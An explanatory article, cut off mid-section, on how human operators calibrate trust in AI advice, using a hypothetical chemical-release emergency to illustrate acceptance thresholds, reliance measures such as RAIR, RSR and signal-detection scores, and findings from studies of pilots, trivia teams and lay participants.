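# When human operators follow AI advice: trust calibration, appropriate reliance and why acceptance differs by task

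## Operators, AI advice and the meaning of calibrated trust

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do on a given task. The idea comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Researchers now apply it to AI systems that advise operators, the people who manage emergencies, operate aircraft, or staff control rooms and security desks. An operator is responsible for a task already under way and decides whether to act on the AI's advice.

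In a hypothetical case, a storage tank at a chemical plant has split and a cloud of chlorine is drifting towards a town. An AI system combines traffic data, the weather and readings from a few gas meters, and shows its recommendations on the screen of the officer in charge. Within ten minutes it recommends that one fire crew drive in by the ring road and avoid the bridge, that a second crew take the next gas reading in a school car park, and that the officer send an alert telling one district to go indoors and shut the windows. The recommendations look alike on the screen, but mistakes about them have different consequences. A bad route delays a crew or takes it into the gas. A badly placed reading wastes a trip and leaves the officer no better informed. A needless alert shuts thousands of people in, and a missing one may leave them breathing chlorine.

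### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

People use "trust" to mean both an attitude and the behaviour it leads to. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose terms much later work has adopted, separates the two. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as an officer sending a crew by the ring road on an AI's advice.

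Other definitions treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as vulnerability itself. Lee and See objected that this confuses trust with the other things that affect behaviour. They adopted a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act. Trust is the attitude in that chain and reliance is the act. Workload, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in her own skill also affect the intention, and a lack of time can stop her from acting on even a firm intention.

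Suppose that forty minutes into the release the officer no longer trusts the route advice, because it has already sent one crew to a closed level crossing. Three crews are now on the radio at once, and she doesn't have time to work out a road from the map, so she accepts the next route. A log of her decisions would show reliance, although a questionnaire would show little trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, write that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, cite earlier work in which a heavy workload led people to see complete reliance as the only way to keep up. Conversely, Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but never find the time to switch it on.

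The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that operators act on. A high rate is weak evidence that operators trust the system, and even weaker evidence that their trust is justified.

### When reliance goes wrong

An operator over-relies on AI advice when she accepts wrong advice that she should have rejected, and under-relies when she rejects correct advice that she should have accepted. Her reliance is appropriate when she accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, as far as she could tell them apart. This last condition matters in an emergency. If a lorry blocks the ring road thirty seconds after she approves a route, and nothing on her screen or the radio could have warned her, approving it was not over-reliance, even though the advice turned out badly.

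Appropriate reliance therefore requires more than a high accuracy score. An officer who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without exercising any judgement. Raees and Papangelis call this mere compliance. How sure the officer must be before she accepts advice, and how researchers count her errors, both depend on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

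Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier named these two failures misuse and disuse, in a classification of how people deal with automation that also included use and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglect, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

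Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which they attributed to designers who fail to account for how rare the danger is. For example, a hypothetical gas detector catches 99 of every 100 leaks and gives a false alarm in one of every 100 safe hours. If a leak occurs in one hour out of 1,000, then 100,000 hours of service will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Staff who hear ten false alarms for every true one will learn to ignore the detector, even though both of its error rates are low.

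Abuse, the fourth term, is a failure by designers and managers rather than operators. It occurs when they automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, without asking whether a person can do it well. Parasuraman and Riley held that such decisions can themselves produce misuse and disuse. They also considered it difficult to predict whether people will use automation, because trust, workload and risk all affect use but interact, and individuals differ greatly.

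### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See identified several properties that trust needs in order to prevent misuse and disuse. The basic one is calibration, which means that trust matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds this capability is overtrust, and they called trust that falls short of it distrust. More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself, and Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, criticize studies that count any rise in trust as a success.

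Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An officer's trust has poor resolution if the system's forecasts improve from nearly useless to nearly perfect but her trust in them rises only slightly.

Specificity is the extent to which trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, the officer trusts the routes and the gas forecasts to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, her trust in the forecast drops when the wind becomes erratic and recovers when it steadies. With low specificity, she trusts the whole system to the same degree in all conditions.

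The chemical release shows why calibration alone is not enough. Suppose the system's routes are right 95% of the time, its forecasts of who will be exposed to the gas are right 60% of the time, and it gives both kinds of advice equally often. Overall, it is right about 78% of the time. An officer who expects that rate has perfectly calibrated trust in the system as a whole, but she trusts its routes too little and its forecasts too much. She will waste time checking good routes and send alerts based on forecasts she should have checked. The figures are invented, but a difference like this between functions is ordinary, because a road network changes slowly and is well mapped, while a gas cloud depends on wind between buildings and on a leak of unmeasured size.

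A single question such as "how much do you trust this system?" cannot detect the problem, so Ventura and colleagues collected ratings case by case. They showed each of 418 lay people in the UK fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions, and asked how much they trusted each assessment, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The participants had trouble keeping the three questions apart. A trust rating may therefore reflect a good deal of guessing about accuracy, at least among people with no training in the task.

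### Do people keep their trust in separate compartments?

The evidence conflicts on whether a fault in one automated component reduces trust in others. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant in the early 1990s, Lee and Moray found that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in the other, independent controllers. Lopez and colleagues review later experiments with aviation gauges and drones, most of which found that one unreliable component lowered trust in reliable ones next to it.

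Lopez and colleagues then tried to use design to get people to trust each part of a system separately. In their simulated smart home, 82 students could set the lights in four rooms by hand or leave the job to a voice assistant. The automation never failed at first, but then the living-room lights began to fail in 40% of trials while the other rooms stayed perfect. Half the students heard one voice for the whole house, and the other half heard a different voice for each room. With four voices, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 on a scale of 100, and trust in the other rooms hardly changed. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, while trust in the other three rooms rose from about 46 to about 65.

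Lopez and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that these students judged the house as a unit. They concede that it can also be read another way, since the lights in those three rooms worked every time and a trust of 65 was therefore closer to the truth than a trust of 42. The four-voice group's trust was more specific, but the one-voice group's trust ended up better calibrated in three of the four rooms. The number of voices made no significant difference to how often the students used the automation, although the averages differed in the same direction as trust.

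Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why the pasteurisation plant and the drones gave different results. The experiments that found contagion often put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, and the plant operators had several days to get to know their controllers. The second reason fits a finding described in PsyPost's news report *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, that experienced fighter pilots kept their trust in reliable drones when another drone in the group was unreliable. The officer at the chemical release is experienced like the pilots but overloaded like the students, so these findings do not show whether one unreliable aid would lower her trust in reliable ones.

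The lights also all do the same job, as do the drones, whereas the officer's system does several different jobs. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines a situation closer to hers. In the study, 20 computer science students used one AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, for five everyday tasks. Trust varied by task and was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, for writing and sending an e-mail to a professor. These differences did not necessarily follow the agent's capability. The students mainly disliked that the agent could do something visible and irreversible in their name, which can be a good reason for caution even when the e-mail is faultless.

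A wide range of functions does not seem to improve people's opinion of an assistant much either. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three. Those who saw three rated the assistant as more versatile, but not reliably as more able, more principled or better disposed towards them. Participants encountered the assistant only briefly and had nothing at stake, so the result is at most mildly reassuring for an officer whose system advises on everything.

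### Four stages at which a machine can help

The system can be described by which part of the officer's work it takes over, as well as by how good it is at each job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four classes of functions that automation can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action.

| Stage | What the machine does at the chemical release | Advice that belongs here |
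|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects meter readings and weather data | Where to take the next reading |
| Analysing information | Forecasts where the gas will be in half an hour | None directly, but the alert depends on it |
| Choosing an action | Compares roads, picks a district to warn | The route and the alert |
| Carrying out the action | Transmits the alert, steers a vehicle | None, as long as the officer decides |

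The suggestion to measure at the school car park fits the first row loosely, because it is also a choice of action, since somebody has to drive there. It belongs in that row because its only purpose is to inform the officer before she decides something else. The alert is the most exposed of the three to error, because a mistake in the readings carries into the forecast and then into the choice of district. If the system sent the alert by itself, it would be acting at the fourth stage, and the officer would have no advice to judge.

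The stage being automated also affects how easily an operator can find out how well a system works. Lee and See point out that when a machine gathers information, people can compare its output with the raw data without relying on it. When a machine carries out actions, they can observe its performance only by letting it act. Lee and See thought this might explain why trust in an automatic controller does not fully recover after the controller improves, because operators who have gone back to manual control no longer see it work.

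Jamieson and Skraaning, two human-factors researchers, agree with their colleague Kaber that models like this scheme may not describe how operators behave in complex systems such as real control rooms. The scheme can sort the officer's three pieces of advice, but it would be rash to use it to predict which ones she will accept.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a more basic problem with calibration, which is that nobody can say whether trust matches capability without knowing when the advice was right. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the tool's distances, but the real decision was whether to walk on, wait or turn back, and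 the tool gave no advice on that. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to using it where the goals and possible outcomes are unclear.

Their objection applies more to some decisions in the chemical release than to others. The officer can learn afterwards whether the ring road was open and how long the drive took. She gets a gas reading within minutes, but it is harder to know whether measuring at another spot would have been more informative. If people stay indoors after the alert and nobody falls ill, she may never find out whether the warning protected them or the gas would have missed them anyway.

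## When accepting advice is right, and how reliance is measured

The officer at the chemical release must accept or reject each recommendation before she can know whether it is right. At best, she can estimate the probability that it is right from the system's past record or from what she can see of the case. How high that probability must be for her to accept depends on how much she would gain from right advice and how much harm wrong advice would do her, so it may be right to accept one recommendation and reject another that is equally likely to be right.

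### The acceptance threshold

Suppose she has already chosen a road for the fire crew and the AI recommends another. If the advice is right, following it leaves her better off than her own plan by an amount G. If it is wrong, following it leaves her worse off by an amount L. With p for the probability that the advice is right, accepting it brings an average gain over her own plan of

p × G − (1 − p) × L

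Rejecting it brings no gain and no loss, because she then carries out her own plan. Accepting has the better expected outcome when the sum above is greater than zero, which happens when

p > L / (G + L)

The fraction on the right is the acceptance threshold. It is 0.5 when the gain from accepting right advice equals the loss from accepting wrong advice, and it falls as the gain grows relative to the loss.

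G and L are measured against the operator's own plan, so the threshold depends on her as well as on the AI. An officer who grew up in the town probably already has a good road in mind. Right advice can save her crew only a minute or two, and following wrong advice means giving up a good plan, so she should require a higher probability that the advice is right than a newcomer who doesn't know the way.

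For a public alert it is easier to count costs. If she sends the alert and the gas never comes, she pays the cost of a needless alert, N. If she holds it back and the gas comes, she pays the cost of a missed one, M. Sending costs (1 − p) × N on average and holding back costs p × M, so she should send the alert when

p > N / (N + M)

This is the same rule as before, since M is what a right alert saves and N is what a wrong one loses.

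Medical statisticians use the rule to judge diagnostic tests, and they also use it in reverse to infer how someone weighs the two kinds of error from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His threshold implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* describes the threshold as the probability at which the decision maker would be indifferent between treating and not treating, which encodes the ratio of the two harms even if nobody has written it down. By the same reasoning, an officer who waits until a gas cloud is more likely than not to reach a district implicitly considers a needless alert as harmful as a missed one.

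### One operator, three acceptance rates

An invented example shows how much the threshold matters. The officer receives ten recommendations, and her trust is perfectly calibrated, so she knows exactly how likely each is to be right: 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The table gives the number she should accept if all ten concern routes, and if all ten concern alerts, under two views of how burdensome an alert is.

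| Decision | Right advice gains or saves | Wrong advice costs | Threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 7 of 10 |
| Alert, by its costs to the town | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 |
| Alert, by the officer's personal costs | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 4 of 10 |

The last row has the same probabilities as the others, but this officer expects more trouble from a needless alert than from a missed one, perhaps because everyone in the district will know that she kept them indoors for nothing.

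A perfectly calibrated operator therefore accepts advice at different rates on different tasks, here 70%, 100% and 40%. A researcher who found these three rates in a log would be wrong to conclude that the officer trusts the AI more on some tasks than on others.

The example also shows the difference between a bad outcome and a bad decision. Of the ten alerts the officer should send according to the second row, between four and five will be needless on average. Sending them all is still the better policy for the town, with an expected cost of 4.55. If she sends only the four most probable ones, she can expect 0.8 needless alerts and 2.25 missed ones, which cost the town 21.05. But sending four is better for her, with an expected cost to her of 13.8, compared with 27.3 for sending all ten. Training her to trust the forecast would not change her decision, because she already believes it. To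 change it, her employer would have to change what a needless alert costs her.

In real cases, most alert recommendations would have lower probabilities than these, because the dangers they concern are rare. For advice on where to take a gas reading, G is hard to state, because a reading is valuable only to the extent that it is expected to improve the decision that follows.

The threshold does, however, help define the two failures of reliance more precisely. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) develop tests of how well employees work with an AI assistant. They treat over-reliance as a criterion for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. On this view, accepting whatever looks more likely right than wrong can be over-reliance on one task and under-reliance on another.

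### What researchers count

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, which companies like because any interaction log contains it. *Measuring What Matters* (Nkoom, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI house-hunting tools, lists it among the few indispensable measures, as a way to detect over-reliance before launch. It also advises teams to track the rate together with how well the houses suited the buyers, which is sound advice because the rate alone doesn't show whether any recommendation was good.

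Researchers have several finer measures, most of which require the operator to commit herself to an answer before she sees the advice.

| Measure | What is divided by what |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Recommendations acted on / all recommendations |
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the AI's / all decisions |
| Switch fraction | Decisions changed to match the AI's / decisions on which the operator first disagreed |
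| Weight of advice | Distance from first to final estimate / distance from first estimate to advice |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected by right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right first answers kept against wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice |

Weight of advice suits numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way. As a formula it is

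weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If the officer expects the gas to reach the school in 30 minutes, the AI forecasts 20, and she settles on 25, the weight is 5/10, or 0.5. It is 0 if she ignores the forecast and 1 if she adopts it. The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, which would give the officer a score of 2 and would mean dividing by zero whenever someone ignored the advice. The correct version measures only how far people move towards the advice, so an officer who moves halfway towards a bad forecast scores the same as one who moves halfway towards a good one.

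The last two measures in the table take correctness into account. They come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, who borrowed a procedure from research on human advisers: a person decides, receives advice, and decides again. When both answers and the advice are each either right or wrong, eight sequences are possible. Schemmer and colleagues keep the four in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, and compute

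RAIR = corrected by right advice / (corrected by right advice + stayed wrong despite right advice)

RSR = stayed right despite wrong advice / (stayed right despite wrong advice + misled by wrong advice)

Suppose the officer first picks a wrong road in 30 cases where the AI recommends the right one, and changes her mind in 18 of them. Her RAIR is 18/30, or 0.6. In ten other cases she picks the right road and the AI recommends a wrong one, and she keeps her answer in five. Her RSR is 5/10, or 0.5. Ideally both ratios would be 1, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, but Schemmer and colleagues expect that nobody will achieve this. Some of an AI's errors follow a pattern that a person can learn to spot, and others are random. Schemmer and colleagues argue that if all the errors were random, a person who cared only about performance should always follow the AI when it is better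 than they are on average and never when it is worse.

The two ratios have to be read together, because an officer can score 1 on either of them without judging the advice at all. An officer who adopts every recommendation has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who ignores every recommendation has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

Measures with the same name do not always have the same denominator. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of times wrong advice overturned a correct first decision, divided by the number of cases in which the person's first decision differed from the advice. The officer above was misled in 5 of 40 such cases, so her over-reliance is 12.5%, although wrong advice misled her in half the cases where it could have. Readers comparing percentages from two experiments need to check which denominator each one used.

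### Two operators who both accept 80 recommendations

Another invented example shows the weakness of the acceptance rate. An AI system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Operators A and B each accept 80 of the 100.

| | Accepts of the 80 right | Accepts of the 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| Operator B | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) |

Operators A and B both accept 80% of the advice they receive. A accepts right advice at a much higher rate than wrong advice. B accepts both at the same rate and could have produced this record by accepting advice at random 80% of the time. Only A distinguishes right advice from wrong, and the overall acceptance rate doesn't measure this difference.

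An operator can be good at telling right advice from wrong and still add nothing to a fairly accurate system, if following wrong advice does little harm. In the earlier route example, right advice gains 6 points and wrong advice loses 4, so A earns 72 × 6 − 8 × 4 = 400 points and B earns 320. But an operator who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them would also earn 400. Of the 20 recommendations that A rejected, 8 were right. That 40% share is exactly the threshold for these routes, so rejecting them made no difference on average. If wrong advice lost 6 points and right advice gained only 4, A would earn 240 points and blind acceptance 200.

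Accuracy has a similar weakness as a measure of the person. Peh and colleagues consider a test in which candidates may use an AI. They define an item's AI floor, c, as the success rate of copying the AI's output. In their model, if a candidate answers an item correctly with probability P, the item gives 1 − c/P times as much information about her as it would without the floor. When copying succeeds 80% of the time and the candidate succeeds 90% of the time, about one ninth of the information is left. An exercise that officers could pass by accepting all of the AI's advice would therefore reveal little about which of them can catch a mistake.

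Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, provides separate numbers for the two things that an acceptance rate mixes together. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. They take the rate at which people follow right advice (hits) and the rate at which they follow wrong advice (false alarms), and convert each into a position on the normal curve, written z. Then

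discrimination d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

response bias c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The bias c, which is unrelated to the AI floor, is negative when a person tends to accept advice whatever its quality and positive when she tends to reject it. Operator A has a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.5, while operator B has a d′ of exactly 0 and a c of about −0.8.

### Agreement without influence

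An operator may accept a recommendation to do what she would have done anyway. If an officer was already going to send a crew by the ring road when the AI recommended it, the log records an acceptance even though the advice changed nothing. A system that recommended only the obvious road could therefore reach an acceptance rate near 100% without improving any decisions.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the advice confirms the person's first answer. They argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) restricts its measures of appropriate reliance in the same way. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the restriction in its definition of the reliance level,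 which is the probability that the decision maker goes with the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from her own.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including dermatologists judging skin lesions, doctors looking for growths in the bowel, and lay people judging hotel reviews, news headlines and suspected deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people's own answers differed from the AI's in about 33% of cases. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but they kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

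If people kept every answer the AI agreed with, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, these figures imply that about three quarters of final answers matched the AI's. When people had disagreed with the AI, though, they switched to its answer less than 30% of the time, and they mostly erred by ignoring good advice. Someone who saw only the three-quarters figure might instead worry about over-reliance. People adopted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time, which corresponds to a bias of about +0.6 and a d′ of only about 0.4. The bias means that they were reluctant to change their minds, and the low d′ means that right advice was only somewhat more likely to move them than wrong advice.

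Such reluctance can make a person with an AI less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an officer chooses correctly between two roads 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 56% of cases. In another 14%, only the officer is right, and at the pooled rate she keeps her answer in four fifths of those, which adds 11 points. In 24%, only the AI is right, and she takes its advice in about a third of those, which adds 8. She ends up right about 75% of the time, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the 80% she would reach by always accepting the advice.

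Comparing people's answers before and after advice shows when the advice changed their answer, but it can miss the influence of advice that confirmed it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI agents as teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer for points. Across 1,440 such decisions, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a right AI answer (under-reliance), and wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7%. But when one of the two AIs agreed with the players' wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. The agreeing AI seems to have made the players keep their wrong answer. The ratios of Schemmer and colleagues would have left out such a case if that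 AI had been the only adviser.

The officer could face the same problem if both her AI and a colleague on the radio advised her. An AI that repeats her mistake may make her ignore the colleague, and counting how often she switches towards the AI's advice would not reveal this.

Asking people for a first answer may also change how they decide. An officer who has written down "bridge" may defend that choice, or she may have thought about the roads more carefully than if she had seen the recommendation first. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in an experiment on predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction at once and others made their own first, and the researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest reconsidering that conclusion, because the best score a perfectly rational participant could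 have reached also differed between the groups. Officers in a real emergency seldom have time to record a first answer, so measures that depend on one suit exercises and simulators better than live operations.

### Accepting too often, or accepting the wrong ones

Guo and colleagues object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. A team of a person and an AI often does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person should have relied on it more. Yet researchers often find that most of the team's mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which the definition counts as over-reliance. The same people then seem to rely on the AI both too little and too much.

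They solve this by counting lost payoff instead of mistakes and dividing the loss into two parts. The steps below apply this to the ten routes from the earlier example, assuming the officer's own choice differs from the AI's on all ten.

1. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Accepting all ten routes brings an expected 14.5 points and rejecting all ten brings 0, so the baseline is 14.5.
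2. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision maker. She accepts the seven routes above the threshold and expects 19.0 points.
3. Suppose the real officer accepts only four routes. If they were the four most probable ones, she would expect 16.0 points. The missing 3.0 points are her reliance loss, the price of accepting too few.
4. In fact she accepts the routes with probabilities 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.95, and expects 7.0 points. The further 9.0 points are her discrimination loss, the price of accepting the wrong ones.

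Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 4.5 points, which is the most a person's judgement could add to the better fixed policy. This officer loses more than that, so she would have done better to accept all the advice. Urging her to trust the AI more could recover up to 3 points, while helping her see which routes are doubtful could recover up to 9.

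Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants accepted too much advice, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained hardly anything by consulting her own judgement. A study like that therefore cannot show how well people combine their judgement with a machine's.

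Berger and colleagues reach a compatible result using their own method. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so accepting more advice would have closed the gap to the better procedure they were testing. On book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, participants were already about as willing to accept advice as they should have been, and only better discrimination between good and bad advice would have helped. A trainer cannot tell from an acceptance rate whether people need to accept more advice or become better at judging which advice to accept.

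### The state of the measurements

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour, kept 22 of 729 search results, and found three views of what to count. Ten studies took the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Another ten used the two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two examined whether the technology dominates the person, for better or worse.

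The same event can have different labels under these views. Suppose the officer first picks a wrong road, the AI recommends a wrong road, and she takes a wrong road. This is over-reliance under the traditional view and detrimental reliance under the dominance view. The two ratios exclude the case because her first answer and the advice were both wrong. If she starts out wrong and right advice corrects her, this is "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, a term that would be a contradiction under the other views.

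The 22 studies also differ greatly from control-room work. In 20 of them the participants were novices, mostly crowd workers hired online, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tested isolated choices with a known right answer, so they provide little evidence of how reliance develops over a shift or a career. The measures would work with professional operators, but the typical values found so far may not apply to them.

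Benk and Sokol object, more fundamentally, that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are different. Studies have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions as evidence of both. In a typical experiment, researchers make the system more or less trustworthy and observe whether people rely on it more or less.

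The officer with three acceptance rates had perfectly calibrated trust throughout, but her reliance changed with the stakes. A researcher who inferred her trust from her reliance would have concluded that it was miscalibrated on at least two of the three tasks. To measure calibration separately, the researcher would have to ask her before each decision how likely the advice is to be right, then compare her answers with what happened. A stated probability doesn't capture all of trust, but the consequences of a needless alert should not affect it.

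Benk and Sokol also argue that the decision theory behind the threshold is unsuitable for many uses of AI. They distinguish risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown but could be found out, from true uncertainty, where even the possible outcomes are partly unknowable. They think maximising expected utility makes sense only under risk and ambiguity, and they cite the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory, who thought it "ridiculous" to apply it under true uncertainty. They say Guo and colleagues' framework works only when the decision problem is already settled.

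For the alert, part of this objection has an answer. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed alert is than a needless one, but the officer and her critics may not need an exact figure. Decision curve analysis deals with the same difficulty in medicine by comparing policies over a whole range of thresholds. It scores each policy by its net benefit,

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

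where n is the number of cases and t the threshold. For the ten alerts, sending all of them has a higher net benefit than sending the four most probable ones at every threshold below 0.375. The town and the officer would therefore have to agree only on whether a missed alert is at least 1.7 times as bad as a needless one, which is much easier to settle than whether the ratio is nine to one. The calculation cannot help if the best course was one that the AI never listed, such as moving the school's pupils out by bus before the gas arrived.

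## How operators decide whether to follow a recommendation, and how experience changes their trust

Operators seldom calculate an acceptance threshold. Their decisions about advice can be divided into six steps, here with the officer's choice of a road as the example:

1. She forms a judgement of her own: the crew should take the bridge.
2. She compares it with the advice, which is to take the ring road.
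3. She weighs how sure she is of each. She drove over the bridge this morning, but the AI has live traffic data.
4. If there is time, she checks, perhaps by asking a crew near the bridge whether traffic is moving.
5. She chooses.
6. She finds out whether the choice was right, or never does, and this affects how she treats the next recommendation.

Researchers have mostly studied these steps one or two at a time. Operators can skip some of them. For example, an operator who sees the recommendation first may never form her own judgement.

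### Pilots who decided first

An aviation experiment followed most of the sequence. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator and asked them to think aloud while they chose an airport for an emergency diversion. Each pilot had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, and the display differed across four groups of eight. The first group saw only the data. The second also got up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. The third got no recommendations, but throughout the flight saw coloured warnings about possible problems at each airport. The fourth got both recommendations and warnings. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, but it had so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why an airport ranked first.

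Every pilot faced the same three emergencies: an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and a power cut that closed Hamburg airport about an hour before they were due to land there.

Some pilots decided first and used the recommendation as confirmation. A few of them deliberately ignored it until they had decided. Others began with airports they had thought of themselves and fell back on the AI's choice when none of these satisfied them. Zhang and colleagues call a third strategy negotiation. The tablet let pilots edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and some did so because they disagreed with a criterion or because their favourite airport was missing from the list. Those whose airport was missing relaxed or removed criteria they thought unimportant, to see whether the system would then recommend it.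 If it did, they took the result as confirmation. One pilot could not get the system to recommend his airport, which made him reconsider.

Pilots made 48 decisions with recommendations on the screen. The researchers recorded confirmation 12 times, negotiation five times and fallback three times. The true numbers may be higher because the researchers could count only what pilots said aloud.

Editing the criteria can be reasonable, for example if the pilot knows that a slightly wet runway is harmless. But if he keeps changing them until the system gives his own answer, its agreement is no longer an independent check on his judgment.

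In the Hamburg emergency, the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Its formula did not account for the other flights bound for Hamburg, which would also have to divert and would soon fill Hanover. Zhang and colleagues had told all the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table. Even so, six of the eight who had only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. Four of the eight who had only warnings did the same, as did three of the eight who had both, but these groups are too small to show whether either differed from the pilots without AI. The two pilots in the recommendations group who did think of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations at first and worked out their own options.

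### Agreement and double counting

When advice matches an operator's first judgement, she tends to become more confident in that judgement. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on people who use AI to diagnose themselves, describes earlier experiments in which advice close to people's own numerical estimates made them more confident, even when they barely changed their estimates. This effect shrank as the advice got further from the original estimate, and eventually disappeared.

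How much the AI's agreement should raise the officer's confidence depends on where the AI got its evidence. Suppose a gas meter near the school convinces her that the cloud is heading there, and the AI agrees. Its agreement gives her a second piece of evidence if it used a different meter, but not if it used the same one. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for failing to account for this kind of overlap. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models its effects.

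In the model, a person and an AI each hold a number of cues, which are pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each adds up its cues into a score called a log-likelihood ratio, written ℓ. The score is positive if the evidence favours yes, negative if it favours no, and further from zero the stronger the evidence is. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. She answers yes if the weighted sum of the two scores is positive:

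w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

A perfectly rational person adjusts both weights for the overlap. A person who neglects it uses the same rule whatever the overlap is:

ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

Here β is 1 if she gives the AI's evidence full weight and less than 1 if she discounts it. Kong and colleagues call β trust, but they infer it from behaviour, so it is closer to what Lee and See call reliance.

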